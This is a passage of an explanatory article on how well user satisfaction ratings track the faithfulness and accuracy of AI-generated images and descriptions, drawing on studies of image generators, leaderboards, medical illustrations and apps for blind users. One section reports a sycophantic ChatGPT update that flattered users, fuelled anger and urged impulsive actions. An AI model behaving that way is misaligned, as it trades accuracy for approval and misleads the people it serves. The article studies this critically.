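# User satisfaction as a measure of faithfulness in AI-generated images and text

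## What satisfaction and faithfulness mean, and how to compare them

User satisfaction is how pleased people are with what a computer system gives them. Researchers were measuring it with questionnaires by the early 1980s, long before generative AI, which produces text, images and other media on request. The usual measure for generative AI is stated satisfaction, which is how pleased users say they are with an output, generally on a rating scale. Companies use these ratings to rank models, decide which to release and train new ones. But a rating records a user's reaction, and people sometimes like an image or an answer that is wrong. How often that happens, and with what kinds of error, determines how reliably a high rating indicates that the output is accurate, matches the request and suits its purpose.

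In the summer of 2025, a police officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to add the department's badge to a photograph of drugs from a recent raid. ChatGPT added the badge but also changed other parts of the picture. The department posted the result on Facebook without noticing; "None of us caught it or realized it," it later wrote. According to the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, hundreds of commenters criticised the picture, some of them pointing out malformed text and muddled lines. The department denied that AI had made the picture and suggested that the packaging was foreign and had carried gibberish from the start. They noticed the differences only when the officer showed a captain the original photograph, in which the packets had English text and the counter held items that were missing from the edited version.

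PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025) explained that ChatGPT had used the uploaded photograph as a prompt for what was in effect a new, similar picture, rather than pasting a badge onto the original. The police defended the new picture even after strangers had told them what was wrong with it. Putting it next to the original changed their minds. This was critical inspection, which means checking an output part by part against the request, a reference or expert knowledge, and people can like an image without doing it.

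### Four standards for one output

An output can be wrong by several standards. The broadest is the user's intention, which is everything the person had in mind, including what they took for granted. The prompt contains only the part of that intention the person put into words, and prompt faithfulness is how far an output contains what the person asked for in the prompt. Papers on image generation also call this alignment or consistency. Factual accuracy is how far an output agrees with the real thing it depicts or describes, regardless of the request. Appropriateness is whether an output suits its use and the people it depicts.

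The Westbrook picture follows the prompt literally, since the officer asked for a badge and got one. It doesn't match the officer's intention, because anyone adding a badge to an evidence photo wants the rest of the photo left unchanged, and would be unlikely to think of typing that. It is also an inaccurate picture of what the police seized, so it is useless as a public record. If the officer had been decorating a flyer for a summer barbecue, the same errors in the background might not have mattered to anyone.

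Other combinations are possible. A picture of a polar bear among penguins on the Antarctic ice can follow its prompt exactly and still be false, because polar bears live in the Arctic. A user might be satisfied with it for a greeting card but not for a school atlas. The prompt "a plant on a bank" can produce a fern on the roof of a bank building, which matches the words but disappoints a user who meant a riverbank.

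An image that looks routine at first glance can also contain factual errors. In January 2026, a local office of the US National Weather Service posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on an AI-generated base map. Mellen reported in *‘Whata Bod’* that the map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed the larger gusts missing "Whata Bod", but neither town exists. The office deleted the post the day the Washington Post asked about it.

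An evaluator therefore has to choose a standard before counting errors, and the choice changes the count. Faithfulness to the prompt is easier to check, because the prompt is on record and a third person can compare the image with it. The user's intention is much harder to determine. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) calls it "near impossible" to describe every detail of an imagined picture in one prompt, so even a carefully written prompt normally leaves out some of what the user intended.

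### Why an image always comes back

A text-to-image model is an AI system that produces an image from a written prompt. Developers train it on very large collections of captioned pictures, many of them from the internet. One search tool for such collections covers more than 5.8 billion image-caption pairs. Through training, the model acquires a latent space, an internal numerical map of how visual patterns relate. A diffusion model, one common design, starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, used a model of human preferences to score the emerging pictures over 40 steps, and found that good and bad results became clearly distinguishable only after about the 30th.

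The procedure produces an image whether or not the prompt makes sense. Simonen and colleagues studied what happens when the words are unfamiliar to Midjourney, a popular image generator. One of their prompts was the Tagalog word "pagpag", which refers to a dish made from scavenged leftovers. It can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud across her face. Unrelated prompts produce much the same few motifs, which the researchers call default images. They compare latent space to a landscape in which known concepts are hills that draw the model towards them. A prompt with no known concept leaves the model on the plain between the hills, where it falls back on generic scenery.

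A default image can look like a faithful response to the prompt. The prompt "modernika" produced a figure who could easily be a fantasy character named Modernika, and a user who had invented the name would have no reason to suspect otherwise. Among 757,728 Midjourney images from short prompts, Simonen and colleagues found 4,715 clusters of similar images generated from dissimilar prompts. These clusters contained just under 5% of the images, a share the researchers decline to generalize to Midjourney as a whole. In longer prompts, a familiar word usually dominates the image, and the unfamiliar one is missing from it.

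A chatbot can reply that a request is unclear, but Simonen and colleagues point out that image models don't do this by default. Some newer systems process the prompt further before drawing. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking mode" that reasons about a basic prompt and can search the web before it produces the final image, which ought to reduce the number of misread requests. The same system refuses some prompts and blocks some finished images for policy reasons, such as violence or sexual content, but these checks don't stop a harmless image of the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products, so if one in a hundred had a fault, there would be 40 million faulty images every week.

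### Where the ratings come from and what they decide

Satisfaction data traditionally comes from surveys. Simonen and colleagues, for instance, showed 48 people a set of images with their prompts and asked them to rate each one from 1 (strongly dissatisfied) to 7 (strongly satisfied). Products collect far more data than surveys do, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tries a new version of ChatGPT on a small number of users before release and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it makes no similar claim about a thumbs-up.

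The third source is the public vote. On the website Arena, a visitor types a prompt, gets responses from two anonymous models and picks one. Arena's *How It Works* explains that the votes feed public leaderboards and that the site shares some of the feedback with developers, including feedback on models they have not yet released. Companies care about their rank. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a gain of 79 Elo points over the previous version. Elo is a scoring system from chess that uses the gap between two scores to predict how often one side beats the other. On the usual scale, a 79-point lead means winning about 61 comparisons in 100. The announcement also lists stronger text rendering, with a gain of 91 points, but that figure reflects votes on prompts that involve text, not a count of spelling mistakes.

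These votes reflect real differences. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, another ranking by votes, covers 165 entries. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, from September 2026, has 1195 points and Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, has 455, a gap at which the newer model should win nearly every time. Some of that gap very likely comes from better prompt faithfulness. But a paired vote only compares two images with each other. If both leave out the same requested object, one of them can still win, and the score won't reflect the omission.

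The wording of the question also matters. When Artificial Analysis launched its image ranking in 2024, it asked voters to select the image that best reflected the prompt. Arena tells visitors to choose the response they prefer. A voter who follows the instructions could answer the two questions differently. Xu and colleagues asked the questions separately. Their trained annotators first rated each image for alignment with the text, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images by preference. The instructions had to include trade-offs for cases where the criteria conflicted. Even so, two annotators agreed on the better image of a pair only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

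Some prompts give voters no basis for judging the images. Arena analysed more than 4 million image prompts and filtered out about 15% as noise, including requests for a résumé in plain text and attempts to edit a picture that the user had not uploaded. Removing these prompts raised the scores of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, because votes on prompts that no image could satisfy had narrowed the gap between them.

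### What a high average leaves open

If a company reports that users approved 84% of a model's images, that figure could come from an accurate model with exacting users or an inaccurate model with easy-going ones. To tell which, someone has to inspect the same images critically and check whether ratings fall when faithfulness falls. If people rate faithful and unfaithful images alike, even a high average carries no information about faithfulness.

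One way to compare satisfaction with faithfulness is to compute the correlation, across many outputs, between how faithful each one is and how highly users rate it. This is useful but can mislead. If users give every faithful image 5 out of 5 and every faulty image 4, the correlation is perfect, but if 4 counts as approval, users have approved every faulty image. The false approval rate, which is the share of faulty outputs that users approve, measures this problem and is 100% in this example. It should be reported with a second measure, because users who reject nearly everything also have a low false approval rate, even though their ratings aren't useful.

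Three quantities are enough for the arithmetic. Let f be the share of outputs that are faulty, a1 the approval rate for faulty outputs (that is, the false approval rate) and a0 the approval rate for faithful ones. Then the share of approved outputs that are faulty is

f·a1 / (f·a1 + (1−f)·a0)

The numerator counts the outputs that are both faulty and approved, and the denominator counts all approved outputs. Suppose, as an invented example, that f = 0.30, a1 = 0.70 and a0 = 0.90. Out of 1,000 images, 300 are faulty and users approve 210 of those. The other 700 are faithful and users approve 630. Users therefore approve 840 images (84%), of which 210 (25%) are faulty. This 25% is easy to confuse with the false approval rate of 70%, which is the share of faulty images that users approve.

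Users approve 84% of the images, but the faulty share is only slightly lower among approved images (25%) than among all images (30%). If users were more watchful and a1, the share of faulty images they approve, fell to 0.20, the faulty share among approved images would drop to about 9%. Overall approval would also drop, to 69%, so the more trustworthy ratings would show lower satisfaction.

The table adds two more invented cases.

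| Faulty outputs (f) | Approval of faulty (a1) | Approval of faithful (a0) | Overall approval | Faulty share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 90% | 84% | 25% |
| 30% | 20% | 90% | 69% | 9% |
| 60% | 80% | 90% | 84% | 57% |
| 5% | 70% | 90% | 89% | 4% |

The first and third rows have the same overall approval, but the faulty share of approved images more than doubles, so approval data alone cannot give the fault rate. The first and last rows differ only in the model, whose share of faulty images falls from 30% to 5%, yet overall approval changes by only five points. Overall approval equals a0 − f·(a0 − a1), so faults lower it only in proportion to the gap between the approval rates for faultless and faulty images, and have no effect on it when that gap is zero.

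All of this depends on deciding which outputs are faulty, which in turn depends on the standard chosen. The Westbrook picture is faithful if the test is whether a badge is present, but faulty if the test is whether it shows the evidence. Each standard has its own f and a1, so a false approval rate measured against one does not apply to another.

### Courtesy and sycophancy

Courtesy, meaning a user's politeness towards a system or a researcher, can distort ratings. For example, someone who thinks an image is mediocre might raise their rating to a 6 because the researcher seems to have worked hard on it.

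Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It changes the output itself, and the user's rating of that output may be sincere. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because of sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported before release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI believes that one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

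Ratings distorted by courtesy and by sycophancy need different repairs. A researcher who suspects courtesy can change how the study asks its questions, or who appears to be asking. Those changes do little against sycophancy, because the users liked the answer and would say so to anyone. In that case, somebody has to check whether the answer was right.

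## Which errors users notice

A rating can only reflect an error if the user has noticed it. In a survey of 48 people, Simonen and colleagues tested to what extent ratings reflect errors. They generated two of the images from prompts they had secretly changed, then showed participants the original wording.

### The missing raven

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies, and each rated four images. The first prompt described a woman in a white dress with "a black raven on top of her head". The researchers had replaced "raven" with the nonsense word "greagoft", but this changed the picture only subtly, and it looked "almost as if a raven could be there". In the second prompt they replaced "leaves and flowers", and the mismatch was easier to see. They left the third prompt unchanged, and the image matched it. Midjourney didn't recognise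 the fourth prompt, so it produced a generic default image.

| Image | Mean satisfaction (1–7) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| "Raven" replaced | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| "Leaves and flowers" replaced | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Unaltered prompt | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Default image | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The researchers counted ratings of 5 to 7 as satisfied and 1 to 3 as dissatisfied. The odds of being satisfied were 10.7 times as high for the raven image as for the leaves-and-flowers image, and 16.2 times as high for the unaltered prompt as for the default image. For example, if three people were satisfied with the raven image for every one who was dissatisfied, about 3.6 people would be dissatisfied with the leaves-and-flowers image for every one who was satisfied.

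Satisfaction was low when the mismatch was obvious. But the raven image, which lacked something the prompt asked for, scored about as well as the image that matched its prompt. If a rating of 5 or more counts as approval, many participants approved a faulty image.

The effect of the missing raven on the rating is harder to estimate, because nobody rated the same picture with a raven in it. The unaltered prompt produced an image of something else, which participants may have liked less for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. If the same picture with a raven would have scored 6, leaving it out lowered the rating by more than a point. The 0.3-point difference between the raven image and the faithful one could also be due to chance. With 48 ratings per image, its margin of error is about 0.8 points, if the ratings are treated as independent.

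The raven ratings were also widely spread, with a standard deviation of 2.0 around a mean of 4.9. Some people may have noticed that the raven was missing and marked the image down, while a larger number didn't. People may also have simply disagreed about the picture. Participants were asked how satisfied they were, not what was missing, and the researchers, not the participants, classed one change as subtle and the other as noticeable.

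Each condition had only one image, so recruiting more participants would give a better estimate of how people feel about these four pictures but reveal little about subtle omissions in general. Studying subtle omissions in general would require many pictures, each in a faithful and a faulty version. The participants were also judging somebody else's prompt, and a user who had wanted a raven would probably have looked for it.

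The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which treats every rating as if it came from a different person. If the same 48 people rated all four images, a paired test would be more suitable, such as McNemar's, which looks at the people whose verdict changed from one image to the other. The gaps of more than two points are large enough that a paired test would probably lead to the same conclusion. The exact odds ratios are less reliable. An earlier draft of the paper, with 30 participants, had similar means, but its odds ratios, expressed in the same direction, were about 13.5 and 4.8.

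Simonen and colleagues suggest that some users fill the gaps in an image themselves, especially if they had no precise picture in mind. They cite the psychologists Max Wertheimer, who studied how people see separate parts as a whole, and Frederic Bartlett, who studied how people reshape memories to fit what they already know. On this account, someone who has just read the word "raven" may see a raven where the picture only hints at one, and an attractive picture may make that easier. This explanation is reasonable, but the survey didn't test it. Participants who noticed the omission and didn't mind would have given the same ratings. The default image's score of 2.4 also suggests that people can't fill every gap.

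### What people see in one second and in twenty

A much larger experiment measured more directly what people notice, though their task was to tell AI-generated images from photographs. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 visitors to a public website. The main phase used 149 real photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The researchers chose these 450 from more than 3,000 because they didn't look artificial at first glance. Visitors correctly classified 76% of the AI-generated images and 74% of the photographs.

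After a visitor's first five images, the website set a random time limit for each new image. People correctly identified 72% of the AI-generated images with one second to look, 77% with five seconds, 80% with ten and 82% with twenty. For real photographs, accuracy stopped improving after about five seconds.

These figures overstate how observant people are, because someone who guesses will be right half the time. If some visitors spot a real clue and the rest guess at random, an accuracy of 72% means that 44% spotted a clue, and an accuracy of 82% means that 64% did. This correction is rough because visitors didn't guess evenly. At the start, they called 63% of images fake.

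Extra viewing time improved accuracy much more for some images than for others. For one picture, 27% of people judged correctly after one second, compared with 70% after twenty seconds.

Kamali and colleagues conclude that more complex scenes are easier to identify as AI-generated because more can go wrong in them. Their accuracy figures only partly fit this conclusion. Accuracy was 73% for portraits, 77% for full-length pictures of one person and 76% for posed groups, but only 73% for candid groups, which the researchers considered the most complex. Portraits and posed groups differed more clearly among the hardest images, with 16% of portraits in the hardest tenth, compared with 3% of posed groups. A portrait often has a simple pose and a blurred background, so there are few places to find a mistake.

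The researchers also sorted the visible faults, or artifacts, into five types. Anatomical faults include extra fingers, and stylistic faults include waxy skin. Functional faults are things that couldn't work or make no sense, such as a guitar with slack strings, a backpack strap that merges into a jacket, or garbled text like that on the packets in the Westbrook police picture. Violations of physics include shadows that point in different directions, and sociocultural faults include swimsuits at a funeral.

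The team looked for these faults in 218 of the harder images. They also used a language model, GPT-3.5, to sort 34,675 comments in which visitors explained why they thought an image was AI-generated.

| Type of fault | Share of the 218 images | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 59% | 21% |
| Anatomical | 51% | 61% |
| Stylistic | 39% | 30% |
| Violation of physics | 9% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | 6% | 4% |

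Functional faults were the most common type in the images, but visitors mentioned anatomical faults almost three times as often. This comparison is rough because the comments also covered the easier images, but the timed trials showed a similar pattern. With one second to look, people identified 55% of the images with functional faults, compared with 59% for anatomical faults and 60% for stylistic ones. Unlimited time improved accuracy by 18% for functional faults and by 11% for each of the other two types. Functional faults are often outside the picture's main subject, and spotting them can take some knowledge of the object.

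Visitors didn't always recognize an AI-generated image, even when it had several faults. One picture had a malformed hand, an oddly shaped table, impossible wall panels and an unnaturally soft face, yet only 38% of visitors identified it as AI-generated.

Choosing between images also removes the more obvious faults. When Kamali and colleagues generated new images from 39 of their prompts, the images they had originally selected were harder to identify as AI-generated than 84% of the new ones. A user who generates several versions and keeps the best-looking one makes a similar selection, so any remaining errors are more likely to be ones the user can't easily see.

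### How far this applies to checking a prompt

The visitors to the website never saw a prompt, and they could identify an AI-generated image from a single clue anywhere in the picture. Someone checking prompt faithfulness has to look for every requested item, and a missing item leaves no clue in the picture. If the prompt asks for a woman with a raven on her head and the raven is missing, there are no malformed feathers to notice, so the viewer can discover the omission only by checking the image against the prompt.

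Judging whether an image is AI-generated and judging whether it matches its prompt can also give opposite results. An image with waxy skin and dramatic lighting may look artificial and still contain everything the user asked for, while a real photograph of a dog would not match a prompt for a cat. An accuracy of 76% at spotting AI-generated images therefore doesn't mean that users catch 76% of departures from a prompt.

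Most differences between the experiment and everyday use suggest that ordinary users notice less. Visitors knew that some images were fake, came to the website to test themselves, and learned the right answer after each attempt. People who ask for a picture of a birthday cake are usually not looking for mistakes, but they know what they asked for, which should help them notice a missing candle. The images date from 2024, and the researchers left out those that more than 90% of people identified, so the exact percentages won't apply to current models. People probably still miss more errors when they look briefly, particularly in details away from the main subject.

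### From an error to a lower rating

Before an error can lower a rating, the user has to look at the relevant part of the image, notice what is or isn't there, recognise it as an error, care about it, and report it. Small losses at each step add up. At a hypothetical success rate of 80% per step, only about a third of errors would affect the rating (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Research on eye movements has made some of these steps easier to observe.

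People who compare images don't look at them for long. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they chose between two images with the prompt on the screen, a task close to what voters do on Arena. Participants took 11 seconds per choice on average, but their eyes rested on each image for only a little over two seconds, near the short end of the range in which visitors to the detection website were still improving. In the last second before choosing, their gaze moved towards the image they were about to pick. The researchers didn't analyse whether people looked at the objects named in the prompt or at faults in the image.

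Where people look may also change on a second viewing. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed 90 people real and AI-generated videos twice each, also without showing them any prompts. In one AI-generated clip, juice poured from a dispenser into a glass, but the level of the liquid never changed. Viewers mostly followed the stream the first time and looked more at the level the second time. The researchers think viewers follow whatever stands out on the first viewing and search for anomalies on the second. But gaze also moved away from the most eye-catching areas when people rewatched real videos, so part of the change may come from having seen the clip before.

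Careful instructions can make people look longer and more systematically. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 29 people to inspect 600 AI-generated images and mark each defect they found. Each person spent about ten hours on the task, or roughly a minute per image. After excluding six unreliable participants, the researchers counted an image as free of defects if most of the others had found none. By that standard, 154 images were free of defects. Of these, 136 showed objects or scenes and 18 showed people or hands, although the full set had about the same number of each kind. The prompts were deliberately complicated, so the failure rate would probably be lower for everyday requests.

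People can look directly at an error and still not recognise it. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, used webcams to track the gaze of 59 people as they judged whether AI had modified a photograph. The edits were small or large, and either plausible (a cat in place of a dog) or implausible (a toaster in place of the dog). Large edits took up about 60% of people's viewing time and small ones about 16%. Plausibility had no clear effect on how much people looked at an edit, but an implausible edit roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer.

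Participants looked at the edit in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials with an edited image, but gave the right answer in only about half of the 1,704. So in at least about 500 trials, they looked at the edit and still thought the image was unmodified. Webcam tracking is imprecise, so some of those looks may have landed beside the edit. The experiment also can't distinguish people who never registered the cat from people who saw it and thought it belonged there. Deng compares these misses with a 2013 experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching lung scans failed to report an inserted picture of a gorilla, even though many had looked straight at it.

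Plausible errors are a particular problem for prompt faithfulness. An image of a cat on a bed looks fine unless the viewer remembers that the prompt asked for a dog. When the prompt isn't enough to check the output, the user may need another reference, as the Westbrook police needed the original photograph. Users who lack the necessary expertise or sight may not be able to check at all.

Users may also notice an error and not care about it. Someone who wants a moody portrait for a book cover might notice the missing raven and still give the image a 6. Simonen and colleagues suggest that people with loose requirements or little patience may accept a default image instead of trying again. The rating is then accurate about satisfaction but misleading about faithfulness. Hu and colleagues asked people to inspect images carefully for defects, but didn't ask whether those defects would stop them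 using the image.

The last step is reporting, and the closest evidence comes from text. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but was then shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

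Some of the people who raised no objection had probably noticed something. Nine participants detected none of their swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. In other cases, participants' written explanations fitted the answer they had originally chosen, not the one on the page. The swaps were hard to catch because the page showed only one answer and participants had to rely on memory, whereas in the raven survey the prompt stayed beside the image. But both experiments recorded only what people were willing to say, and Wu found that this can leave out things they noticed.

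*Characterizing the Flaws of Image-Based AI-Generated Content* (Vasir and Huh-Yoo, 2025) sorted 482 Reddit posts about flaws in AI-generated content into four themes: logical fallacy, AI surrealism, misinformation and cultural bias. Such posts show which errors bother people enough to complain, but not how many similar errors went unnoticed or how many users noticed one and didn't report it.

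## Images and descriptions that users cannot check themselves

Someone who overlooked the missing raven could still find the omission by comparing the picture with the prompt again, but looking again doesn't help with some outputs. A patient may not know which tendons run through the wrist, a blind person can't compare a description with the photograph, and someone from Norway may never have seen a South Indian drum. These users can rate an output carefully and sincerely and still miss errors that an expert would spot at once. Most can still check part of an output by using what they know, asking a friend or trying the answer out, and the errors they catch this way are the most likely to lower their ratings.

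### Medical illustrations

In *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies that systematically graded AI-generated medical images. In one of these studies, Temsah and colleagues (2024) used DALL-E 3, an image generator OpenAI has since replaced, to draw 110 pictures of normal hearts and hearts with congenital defects. Thirty-three health professionals each rated every picture, giving 3,630 ratings. They judged the anatomy incorrect or fabricated in 80.8% of ratings, the text in the picture wrong in 85.2%, and the picture unusable for medical education in 78.1%.

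The nurses and junior trainees on the panel called the anatomy accurate, the labels useful and the picture fit for teaching more often than their colleagues did. The most likely explanation is that they knew less about the heart and recognised fewer errors. But they also found more of the pictures attractive, and judging that takes no cardiology training. Part of the difference may therefore be that they gave higher ratings in general, or that finding a picture attractive led them to rate it higher on every question. Temsah and colleagues warned that vivid pictures could persuade people without specialist knowledge.

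A second study in the review compared raters who were closer in expertise. Yang and colleagues (2025) asked ophthalmologists with different amounts of experience to rate AI-generated pictures of the front of the eye, and the senior ones were more critical. Visible signs of disease looked more plausible than the fine structure, so a rater had to know the fine structure well to find the worst faults. Senior doctors may also be stricter in general, which the study can't rule out.

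Appearance and accuracy are easier to tell apart when raters score them separately, as in Duggan, Mohamed and colleagues' *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education* (2025). The researchers asked six image generators for labelled, anatomically accurate pictures of five common hand operations as visual aids for patients. They collected 50 pictures of each operation from each generator, 1,500 in all. A hand surgery fellow, a resident and a medical student scored every picture from 0 to 2 on five criteria.

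DALL-E did best overall. Its average marks were:

| Criterion | DALL-E's average (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Detail and clarity | 2.00 |
| Appropriate surgical site | 1.10 |
| Lack of fabricated anatomy | 0.96 |
| Legible labels | 0.89 |
| Anatomical realism and accuracy | 0.80 |

All but three of the 1,500 pictures contained some invented anatomy. The prompt explicitly asked for accuracy, so an inaccurate picture was also unfaithful to it.

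Most of these generators would probably impress a patient who could judge only how sharp and detailed a picture looks, though Duggan and colleagues didn't ask any patients. Midjourney's pictures averaged about 3.2 points out of 10 across the five operations, and 1.99 of those points came from detail and clarity. Duggan and colleagues cite earlier research in which visual aids made surgical patients more satisfied and less anxious. If that also holds for pictures with invented tendons, a clinic that started using such pictures could see its satisfaction scores rise.

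The study compares the generators with a "control", which is an assumed perfect score of 10 and not a score given to human-made pictures. When DALL-E matches the control on detail and clarity, it has therefore only received full marks. *Assessment of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Creating Medical Illustrations*, a 2024 study of corneal transplant pictures, compared AI-generated images with existing illustrations. Its two AI models also produced images with excellent clarity, but according to Wang and colleagues they scored 29.2% and 37.5% overall, against 97.1% for the human-made illustrations. ChatGPT-4o graded the same pictures and gave the AI-generated ones higher scores than the human reviewers did.

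In 2025 Bae and colleagues found that later versions of DALL-E and Midjourney produced better images than older ones, though they still thought the work needed a professional medical illustrator. In 2026 Albadawi and colleagues had a radiologist and two anatomists grade 12 pictures of the heart, kidney and brain from four services. Google's Gemini handled complex structures best, but accuracy fell as the structures became more complicated. Twelve pictures are far too few to estimate an error rate, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the 15 studies differ too much in topics, prompts and model versions to combine into one number.

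The percentages from DALL-E 3 therefore describe an earlier stage of these tools. Better generators make fewer errors, but patients' ability to spot errors changes less, because patients still lack the anatomical knowledge and the remaining errors may be ones that only a specialist can see.

### Descriptions for blind and low-vision users

Blind and low-vision people use apps that describe photographs. For example, a user can photograph a pill bottle, hear a short description and ask what the label says. Like a generated image, the description is faithful if it matches what it is supposed to represent. Many users rely on the app because they can't see these details, so they can't check the description by sight.

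The best evidence comes from Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. They built VisionPal, an app based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures and text, and gave it to 13 blind people and seven with low vision. Over two weeks in late 2024, participants used the app 551 times and completed 446 of the short surveys it offered after each use.

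| Rating | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 227 (51%) | 109 (24%) |
| 4 | 98 (22%) | 161 (36%) |
| 3 | 90 (20%) | 150 (34%) |
| 2 | 16 (4%) | 12 (3%) |
| 1 (lowest) | 15 (3%) | 14 (3%) |

Satisfaction averaged 4.13 and trust 3.76, but the gap is hard to interpret because the scales had different labels. A 3 for satisfaction meant "neither dissatisfied nor satisfied", while a 3 for trust meant "somewhat trustworthy", which is mildly positive.

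The researchers then checked the app's output against the photographs. They found no invented details in 92% of the opening descriptions. The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Participants asked 549 questions that could be answered from the photograph.

| Response to the question | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Partially correct, nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
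| Partially incorrect | 43 | 7.8% |
| Incorrect | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question or failed technically | 22 | 4.0% |

In total, 122 responses (22.2%) contained false information. Among questions that got an answer, the share was 26%. Reading text was the most common request and had the highest error rate, with false information in 54 of 156 responses. Some of these errors were small but dangerous, such as giving a medicine dose as 100 mg instead of 200 mg, when both doses sound equally plausible.

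Some of the false answers almost certainly came from sessions that the user rated as neutral or good, or didn't rate. If all 122 had come from the 31 sessions with low satisfaction, those sessions would have averaged about four false answers each, but conversations averaged fewer than two questions. Comparing the 22% rate of false answers with the 7% rate of low satisfaction doesn't show that users missed two-thirds of the errors, because participants rated a whole session, which could include an accurate description and several answers, and 105 sessions have no complete survey.

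Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report that low ratings typically followed inaccurate answers when the user had some working knowledge of the right one. One participant gave the lowest satisfaction score after the app misread an aeroplane seat number, which caused confusion during boarding. Another gave a low trust rating after the app said there was no blue mould on a piece of cheese, but a friend could see it. A third found that the app had given the wrong position for a button on a car stereo. These participants discovered the errors by acting on the answer or by asking someone who could see.

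Satisfaction and trust also varied with the task. Participants were dissatisfied in 20% of the sessions in which they wanted to locate an object, compared with 7% overall. The app often gave wrong positions, and a person who reaches for headphones that aren't there notices the error immediately. Participants gave a trust rating of at least 4 in every session in which they wanted to learn about a subject, such as the origin of a bottle of Greek alcohol, though they would have had trouble checking such answers. Both groups of sessions were small, so the difference is only suggestive.

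Participants also objected to faults they could hear. The researchers attribute the weaker ratings for text-reading tasks to inconsistent reading and unpredictable refusals. For example, the app read one person's letter aloud in full but refused to read another's. Users can easily notice a refusal, but not a wrong digit. One participant complained that getting all the information was "like pulling teeth", which is a fair complaint about the service but doesn't show whether the information was correct.

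The ratings still have some value, because users seem able to tell a bad system from a good one over two weeks, even though they have more trouble judging individual answers. In an earlier diary study with an older captioning model, the same research group found that only 32% of descriptions received the top accuracy score, and satisfaction averaged 2.76 out of 5. Both rose sharply with GPT-4o. VisionPal also let people ask questions, which the older app did not, so accuracy may not account for the whole increase in satisfaction.

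The participants were experienced users of such apps, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the answers alone. Beginners might catch fewer errors. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment in which Huh and colleagues asked 20 blind and low-vision people to score AI answers to questions about photographs. These participants tended to find long answers plausible whether or not the answers were correct.

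A user who can't see a photograph may not know that it is blurred or that half the label is out of frame. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four models on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind people. The best model identified 98% of products correctly in good photographs and 75% in poor ones. When a photograph had several faults, accuracy fell to 69%. The paper also cites an earlier test in which blind and low-vision participants used an object recogniser on groceries and caught only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts. Many of the items had similar shapes and sizes, so participants couldn't always identify them by touch.

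In a survey of 86 users, Garg and colleagues found that the most common error people encountered in product descriptions was missing information, such as a brand name or the ingredients. That may be partly because missing information is easier to notice than wrong information. Users who ask for the ingredients know when they don't get them, but have no reason to object if they hear the wrong ones.

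### Cultural details

Sighted users also have difficulty checking an image of something they have never seen. A picture of a festival or a traditional garment can look convincing to everyone except the people who know it. Studies that compare cultural insiders with outsiders show where their judgements differ.

*Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these comparisons, with more than 65,000 judgements from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. One person from each region judged each item. The images were real photographs and pictures from two older AI models, showing six everyday things, including cars, cooking pots and plates of food. In one task, people said which regions the object and its background could have come from.

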